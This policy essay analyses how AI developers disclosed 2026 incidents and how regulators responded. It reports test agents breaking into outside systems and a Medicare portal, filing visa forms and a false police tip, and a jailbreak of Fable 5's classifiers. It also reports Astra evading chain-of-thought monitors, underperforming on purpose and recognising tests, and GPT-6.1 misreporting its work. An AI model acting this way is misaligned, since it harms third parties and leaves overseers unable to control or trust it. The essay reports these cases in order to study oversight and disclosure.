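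Anthropic wrote that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", a software engineering practice that, like just culture, looks for causes before looking for someone to blame. It also listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developer does not intend.

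In September, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. Its models had often said they were in a simulation, and Anthropic had assumed they believed it. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims in July, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. The September account also says that one model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, where the July post had described access to a database with several hundred rows.

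The fast search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering records for METR, in test runs the search had not covered. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

A quick report is therefore likely to contain mistakes, and some of them will favor the company. If a regulator punished every error, companies would report more slowly and have lawyers write the reports. Anthropic's July post would probably qualify for the good-faith exemption in the American state laws, because the company said that the post reflected its current understanding and that corrections would follow.

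Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI did. METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who were free to share confidential information. The agreement was for eight weeks, and either side could propose extending it.

Anthropic could not have kept every incident secret. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, revealed that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organizations in one of its own tests. One agent made fake online profiles to pressure a person who reviewed changes to a software project. Unlike an employee, an outside tester can publish such a result without risking a job at the developer.

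### Meta and Google

Meta announced on August 5 that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. It blamed a misconfiguration in testing by the contractor Irregular, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had named Irregular six days earlier and said it was conducting its own investigation. Meta may have learned of the problem from Irregular or searched its own logs after reading Anthropic's post. Either way, when several developers share a contractor, it is harder for any one of them to keep an incident quiet.

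In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability, guessing passwords in one case and finding them in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google may have told the three companies much earlier, since warning a victim and telling the public are separate decisions. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all publicly disclosed similar incidents by September, before Google did.

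Publication clearly helped in at least one case. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find break-ins that neither it nor its victims had noticed, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says it publishes failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same ones. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to a regulator that didn't share it, Anthropic's models might still be running on machines with an open internet connection. NASA avoids this problem by sending out alerts without the reporter's name. There are so few AI developers that an alert about a swarm of agents breaking into a model-hosting company would have revealed whose agents they were, but a warning to check test machines for internet access could have gone out without identifying anyone.

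### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched billions of its old test and training runs. By August 12, its security team had recorded another break-in. On June 18, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, had blocked it. The agent got past the blocks and read both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

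OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. That was 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. OpenAI described what the agent had done in some detail, including that it had created a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national officials responsible for cybersecurity and AI safety.

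Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23, while in New York for a United Nations meeting. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that he also said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted the company's protocols were not good enough. The minister responsible for the agency conceded it could manage the inbox better.

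On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports, none of which mentioned Medicare. The framework puts incidents that affect someone else on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, and Tom's Hardware thinks this explains the omission. Such a delay can be justified, because announcing a hole in a government website before anyone has fixed it invites other attackers. Emails the Australian government later released show that its staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

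None of this explains why OpenAI waited at least 29 days to write to the agency that had to fix the vulnerability. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what the agent had done, because it was reviewing so many runs. It may also have considered the case minor, as Australian ministers later did. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".

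### Visa applications and a false homicide tip

In October Anthropic reported several more unintended actions by its models. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

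In another test, a model visited randomly selected websites and came across a Philadelphia police page that asked for information about unsolved murders. On July 18 it submitted a tip, falsely saying that it might have seen someone connected with a killing. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, buy things or enter personal data, but had not clearly ruled out submitting forms. The police spam filter caught the tip, so no detective read it.

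Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police about it on October 7 and met them the next day. The police made the incident public on October 9 and called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Anthropic learned of the tip after 72 days, and the call to the police came nine days later. A penalty for late notice could have shortened only those nine days. Shortening the first 72 would have required better monitoring, so a legislature that wanted victims to hear sooner would have to require developers to review their test logs within a set time, such as a week. In the Medicare case, by contrast, more than a third of the delay came after OpenAI had recorded the break-in.

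According to Reporter.gr's Greek news report *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Anthropic said it had told the White House about these cases and notified every agency involved. The company also promised to report new cases as it found them.

### How officials responded

Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on August 10, eleven days after the company's first disclosure, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. In a follow-up letter, they complained that Anthropic had not answered their question about whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23. They also asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. They pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report and held back its largest planned training run, and asked whether Anthropic would do something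 comparable.

In this exchange, OpenAI's disclosure became a standard for judging Anthropic's. This comparison puts useful pressure on the less forthcoming company. But Anthropic received these questions because it had volunteered the incidents. A developer that had found the same break-ins and said nothing would have received no letter.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the disclosures did not cause it, though they may have given the FTC more to examine.

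The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CNA explains that these could include hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. A developer that reports an incident may therefore be giving the FTC evidence that an earlier safety claim was false. Hoefer argues that candid reports in general give plaintiffs and prosecutors the information they need, because they set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew.

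Australia set up a task force to review how the government handles AI incidents and check whether OpenAI had broken the law. Government sources thought a breach unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report that relays Australia's ABC. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. The government now wants tougher penalties in the AI law it plans to pass in 2027. OpenAI's late report may therefore expose all developers to tougher penalties, including those that reported on time.

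### The White House task force

According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the visa applications led to the first "action" by the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created earlier in October. The task force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and fix the harm immediately. Its leaders warned that delayed notification, inadequate corrective action and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

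The warning stated no penalties. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules, but it put one member in charge of designing a reporting process.

A threat without a stated penalty is hard to put into the inequality. A company might reasonably treat it as zero because no statute backs the threat, though the federal government can hurt an AI developer in other ways. In June an export control directive led Anthropic to disable access to its most powerful models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. After that, a developer may fear the task force more than California's $1 million fine. It may also fear that reporting will bring the same treatment as silence, because the task force issued its warning after a company had reported itself.

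Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in January 2025, is one of the four leaders of the task force that tells the developers to report their incidents. The FTC is also investigating those developers.

Aviation did the opposite, moving pilots' reports from the FAA to NASA because pilots distrusted the agency that could suspend their licenses. Unless the Super Intelligence Force restricts how reports may be used, nothing obvious prevents Ferguson's agency from using what a developer tells it. Even if Ferguson never passed on a report, a company's lawyers would have to assume that he could.

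There are two arguments for sending reports to someone with the power to act on them, though neither requires that person to investigate the companies that report. The task force, unlike NASA, could press a developer to shut down an unsafe test the same day. A neutral recipient would also protect a frontier developer less than it protects a pilot, because it is easier to tell which developer sent a report.

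### Whether prompt disclosers fared better

Anthropic told its first victims within three days of finding the break-ins, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. OpenAI got the harsher response. A prime minister criticized it by name, its chief executive had to apologize, or come close to apologizing, for its procedures, and a government cited the case as a reason for tougher penalties. Members of Congress sent Anthropic a polite but persistent letter.

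The cases differed in their victims as well as in speed. OpenAI's agent had broken into a government website, while Anthropic's models had broken into companies that nobody has named. Governments may react more strongly when they are the victim. The Philadelphia police were as blunt as Albanese, although Anthropic had told them nine days after finding the tip and the incident caused almost no harm.

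In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection, but still faced a Senate inquiry and an investigation by California's attorney general. That breach was also the most serious of the year. No two of these cases differ only in how quickly the developer reported, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of reporting quickly. The FTC is investigating both prompt and slow companies, which suggests that at least one regulator has not visibly rewarded speed.

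The companies also had reasons to disclose that were unrelated to regulators. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering in June, before it found any of the break-ins. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to hide bad news, which could lower the share price, but it also has a reason to publish, because investors who discover a hidden incident after buying can sue. Anthropic had also built its reputation on safety and was calling for stricter regulation of the whole industry, so a frank report supported its case.

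The offering took place on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record. The disclosures of four break-ins, 20 visa applications and a false murder tip had evidently not scared investors away. This suggests that the other losses from disclosure, the D in the inequality, may be smaller than companies fear, at least for incidents that do little damage. But nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the disclosures. Anthropic's conduct before the sale also doesn't show how it will behave now that bad news can move its share price every day.

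### Whether disclosure slowed afterwards

Companies continued to disclose incidents after the first official inquiries, and the number of reports shows no sign that the inquiries deterred them. Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in a month after the first congressional letter, and published its October report after the FTC's investigation was confirmed. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic also committed to regular reporting.

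That number is a poor guide, though, for much the same reason as in aviation. Every event in the table happened between January and August. The September and October reports came largely from searches of old logs, and some of those searches had begun before any official responded. Once the companies have worked through the backlog, the number of reports will probably fall, even if the companies have not become more secretive. It could also fall because developers now seal their test machines properly.

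The time between finding an incident and telling the victim would be a better measure, but there are too few cases. Anthropic took three days in July and nine in October. The longer delay might reflect growing caution, or it might just be harder to find the right person at a police department. The task force's warning came after all of these reports, so none of them can show its effect.

Outside researchers may eventually provide a better test of whether developers disclose their incidents. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, reported on September 28 that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but it could not confidently attribute these to OpenAI too. Suppose outside researchers find ten incidents in a year, all traceable to one developer. If the developer had already reported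 eight of them, it is probably reporting most of what happens. If it had reported only two, it is either hiding incidents or failing to notice them. This comparison would not rely on the developer's own account, though it would cover only incidents that leave traces outside the company.

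## Worrying test results where nothing has yet gone wrong

Outside researchers can discover an incident from the traces it leaves on other people's computers. But a dangerous test result, such as a finding that a model can break into well-protected systems, has no victim to complain about it, and the only record may be in the developer's own files. The developer also chose to run the test, and the result may force it to give up a product it has already built.

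Suppose that disclosing a worrying test result would cost a developer $100 million in delays, and that outsiders have a 2 percent chance of learning about it some other way. If there is no underlying penalty, the inequality N > (F + D)(1 − p)/p implies that the penalty for concealment must exceed $4.9 billion to make disclosure the less expensive choice. Section 8(e) at least requires chemical companies to report such results, while SB 53 only requires large AI developers to submit summaries of the risk from internal use.

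### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems, and Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

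Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

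Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. on June 12, they gave it 90 minutes to do so without giving any details of the threat, according to a source at the company. A letter that afternoon barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

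In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also notes that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

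Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks away. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to notify them of significant jailbreaks.

Other developers could draw opposite lessons from this. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access. If so, the government was punishing a slow response, and developers should take outsiders' findings more seriously. But cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic, which had told officials about the release several times beforehand and had American and British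 government testers help it look for jailbreaks.

The letter also did not explain what kind of finding justifies a shutdown. A developer that discovers a minor jailbreak in its own model therefore can't tell whether reporting it would mean a few hours of work or three weeks of lost sales. Its lawyers might well advise it to fix the problem quietly. In a LinkedIn post that CyberScoop quotes, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the administration's wider approach to AI chaotic and unpredictable.

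Anthropic has proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. A published scale would give developers some idea of what to expect when they report, but the companies drafting this one would also be grading their own products.

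The government has also given developers a reason to make their models look less capable. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. Gold's (2026) *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners because of its capabilities. OpenAI did so but objected to the process. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". A developer can avoid such restrictions if its tests place its next model just below Mythos.

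### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a goal.

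On August 6, after several days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for its next model, Astra. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and said it would ask government agencies and safety organizations to test the model.

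OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Under expert supervision, it also broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on September 1.

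After Astra's perfect score, OpenAI ran a harder test and accepted the result, though it could easily have avoided this conclusion. It had a good excuse to dismiss the perfect score, because Astra might have seen the answers, and it could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

The designation's burden on OpenAI was manageable, though. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after its first warning, but at first restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Some of the delay was a response to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. The most lasting burden may be monitoring, which takes 20 percent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

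A dangerous capability can also help sell a product. Security companies want a model that finds flaws nobody else has found, and OpenAI marketed Astra as a leader in the field. OpenAI's other losses from disclosure, D, were therefore smaller than they would have been for a finding that only made the product look worse.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed unwelcome findings about Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down while working, which monitoring programs read for signs of misbehavior. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught. OpenAI published these findings on launch day, along with its claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, drew on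 Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, to argue that researchers could not confidently control the model.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the plan after internal safety tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

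OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for the following month, although no victim or regulator had forced it to. But customers would probably have noticed an agent that misreports its own work, and the company was already dealing with investigations into earlier escapes. It also still had GPT-6 Astra on sale. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a product over a bad result, but it happened at a time when releasing the product would have been unusually risky.

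The disclosure left out important details. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. If OpenAI later releases an improved version, outsiders will need to know which evaluations these were to check whether it passed them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

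A company's threshold matters only if crossing it has consequences. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models, included a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A revision dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Unlike the other three cases, this one changed the consequences of future findings. Under the old pledge, a single bad test result could have stopped development while competitors carried on, which gave Anthropic a strong reason not to find one. Without the pledge, Anthropic's researchers can report the same result with much less harm to the company. The tradeoff, as with abolishing a fine for everyone, is that the company also has less reason to get safeguards ready in time, and a warning is of little use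 if development continues regardless.

Anthropic's pledge was voluntary, so regulators could not penalize the company for revising it. The revision means that a developer can remove a self-imposed penalty when it becomes burdensome, which is also when it is most likely to matter. Anthropic could still stop, as it did in July when it halted its hacking tests on the day it began searching for break-ins.

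### Ways to avoid a bad result

Polinsky and Shavell showed that companies test less when they have to disclose the results. A developer can also stop a test early. The table shows how likely a developer is to see no attacks if a model attacks something outside its task in 2 percent or 0.1 percent of runs.

| Number of runs | Model attacks in 2% of runs | Model attacks in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
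| 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 200 | 2% | 82% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 37% |

A developer that stops after 20 runs will probably see no attacks with either model, and can truthfully report that. Once the model is on the market and completing millions of tasks, even the lower rate means thousands of attacks. A test report should therefore give the number of runs as well as the result.

Developers can also choose which risks and models their rules cover. In April 2025, OpenAI downgraded persuasion as a risk in its framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that he wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.1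 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. Both decisions made an unwelcome disclosure less likely, but neither proves that this was the purpose or that OpenAI tested less.

There is little direct evidence that developers skip tests or end them early to avoid bad results. The Astra case suggests the opposite. OpenAI also keeps a public log of changes to Astra's system card, where it reports correcting health benchmark results after finding a misconfiguration (OpenAI, 2026). But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record, and reviewers of a system card can usually judge only the tests it describes.

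Even an honest and thorough test can mislead. Transformer points out that Astra is remarkably good at recognizing when someone is testing it, so it may behave better in tests than in actual use.

### Compulsory tests and government evaluators

A regulator can require a developer to run tests, as EPA does when it orders tests of a chemical. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to assess the systemic risks of their models. But someone still has to decide which tests are good enough, and a test written into law would soon be out of date. If a rule had required ExploitBench, Astra's perfect score would have shown only that the test was too easy or that the model had seen the answers. A regulator could instead choose new tests for each model and keep them secret until the model is finished, but it would need staff who can write them.

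The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has such staff, and its work on Astra shows why a second set of tests is useful. OpenAI set up decoy targets to test whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. In tests without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. AISI ran different simulations and found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Both results can be correct because the tests measured different situations. But anyone who read only OpenAI's comparison would think Astra was safer than Sol, and would not know that it did worse in AISI's simulations.

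AISI depends on developers to give it models before release, and it cannot block a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and later lifted them. A developer that gives CAISI a model to test may therefore be giving evidence to the department that can take the model off the market. Pilots faced the same conflict before NASA took over their reports. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic developed the model and is reporting their opinion secondhand.

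### Evaluators inside the company

Government testers have usually seen a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models can recognize tests. Apollo recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. It stands to gain from this, but the Hugging Face breach supports its argument. No test of the finished model would have found the warnings of May and June, which were in OpenAI's logs and in its staff's reactions to them.

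Anthropic pledged in September to host independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

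Outsiders mainly affect the chance that a hidden result is discovered. If six of them raised that chance from 2 percent to 50 percent, the concealment penalty needed in the $100 million example would fall from $4.9 billion to $100 million, which is still a hundred times California's maximum fine. But METR can publish what it finds, so a developer that hid a result would also risk its reputation.

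Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, details of a model's design, and anything covered by attorney-client privilege. Privilege could become a loophole if Anthropic had its lawyers commission the most sensitive inquiries. METR is allowed to tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal, so readers could notice if Anthropic used the loophole heavily. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish anything.

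Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its inspectors, either company can presumably stop admitting evaluators.

It is harder to make evaluators financially independent of the developer. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But its first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it has run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would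 not qualify under that rule, but nonprofits that use their own funding would. Anthropic is discussing pilots with some of these nonprofits, but few have enough money to examine several large developers for years.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the weaker White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

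Evaluators also learn much less from working inside a company if its employees won't talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

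Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public. Developers would gain less from vague descriptions, and evaluators would depend less on what employees volunteer. For example, if a developer claims that it monitors every agent it runs internally, an evaluator can check 100 randomly chosen runs. Finding ten unmonitored runs would disprove the claim, even if no employee had mentioned a problem.

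## Proposals to protect AI incident reports

Governments can make reporting less risky for companies by limiting what officials, courts and competitors may do with a report. American law already does this for reports of cyberattacks, and one of the AI bills in Congress uses much of the same wording.

### What companies get for reporting cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyberattacks. If a bank identifies an attacker's internet address, removes irrelevant personal data, and follows the act's procedures, it can send the address to the government or to other banks, and nobody can sue it for sharing. Competitors can exchange such information without breaking antitrust law. The government must withhold it from people who file public records requests, the bank keeps any legal privilege it had, and regulators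 may not use the information against the bank's lawful activities.

These protections expired on January 30, 2026, and the renewal President Trump signed four days later ran only through September 30, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). Anything a company shared before a lapse stays protected, but a lawyer planning a long-term sharing arrangement can't count on the act still being in force a year later.

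The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In return, nobody can use the report in court, or demand the drafts and emails that the company wrote solely to prepare it. Regulators generally may not base an enforcement case on information they got only through the report. The act also exempts reports from public records requests and preserves attorney-client privilege.

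A company that stays silent can lose these protections. If CISA suspects an unreported attack, it can ask the company about it and issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. It can then pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it. Companies are therefore safer if they report voluntarily, and this incentive doesn't require anyone to calculate a penalty discount.

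This arrangement is largely untested because the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026. The act also mainly protects victims, so in the Hugging Face breach it would suit Hugging Face better than OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. Legislators may be less willing to protect a company whose product caused the damage.

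### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They compared the systems on seven design choices, including who sends reports, who receives them, and whether reporting is mandatory.

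Wei and Heim found that an incident reporting system can aim to help an industry learn or to hold companies accountable, but few systems do both because the two goals usually require opposite designs. Companies will not volunteer candid accounts to an agency that fines them for what they admit. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need several systems, such as a voluntary one modeled on the FAA's and another in which citizens' reports can lead to audits.

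Few reporting systems combine penalties with protection for honest disclosure, but that does not show that the combination fails. Denmark fined air traffic controllers who did not report incidents and protected those who did, and reports of aircraft flying closer together than allowed roughly tripled. Penalties conflict with honest disclosure when an agency uses a report to punish people for the event it describes. A penalty for not reporting avoids this conflict because it does not make an honest report riskier to send.

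Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many sources. They cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7 percent. In AI, contractors, cloud companies and victims may each know part of what happened. Their reports would add to the developer's account, and the developer would be more likely to report an incident if it expected others to report it.

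*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organization GovAI, includes among its seven recommendations a trial of safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. Kara also wants developers to report near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Other recommendations would require them to preserve specified data, make AI agents easier to trace to whoever runs them, submit to independent investigations of serious events, and plan repairs that someone checks.

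Several of these recommendations would make a safe harbor more effective. In this report's opening example, even if the fine is waived for developers who report, the penalty for concealment must exceed 35 million dollars to make reporting worthwhile. If making agents traceable raised the chance of discovery from 10 to 30 percent, a penalty of a little over 8 million dollars would be enough.

A trial of the safe harbor would be hard to evaluate because there are too few developers for a useful control group, and any change in the number of reports could reflect a change in the number of incidents. A regulator could address this by protecting only one kind of event at first, such as escapes during testing, and asking evaluators inside the companies to check a random sample of test logs. If developers had reported four of the ten escapes in the sample before the trial and eight of ten afterwards,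 the safe harbor would probably explain some of the increase.

### Sharing within the industry

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a private channel for sharing information about the risks of their most advanced models. They agreed to it in March 2025 as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information they share: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

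The forum says its members have made concrete improvements because of sharing, but it gives no figures. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that this sharing has limits. Anthropic began searching its old logs only after OpenAI announced the break-ins publicly, although both companies belonged to the forum and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought the May events were worth sharing. The events also did not fit the forum's categories well, because the most useful lesson for another developer was to check whether its test machines were really offline.

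The forum wants companies to report near-misses mainly through voluntary channels like its own. It argues that a broad legal duty to report would bury serious reports under minor ones and might discourage companies from sharing early warnings with each other. GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be compulsory. The forum's concern about volume is reasonable, but its members would choose what to share, and a voluntary channel gives them no reason to mention a near-miss that makes them look careless. A short standard form for minor events would address the volume problem without leaving that choice to the companies.

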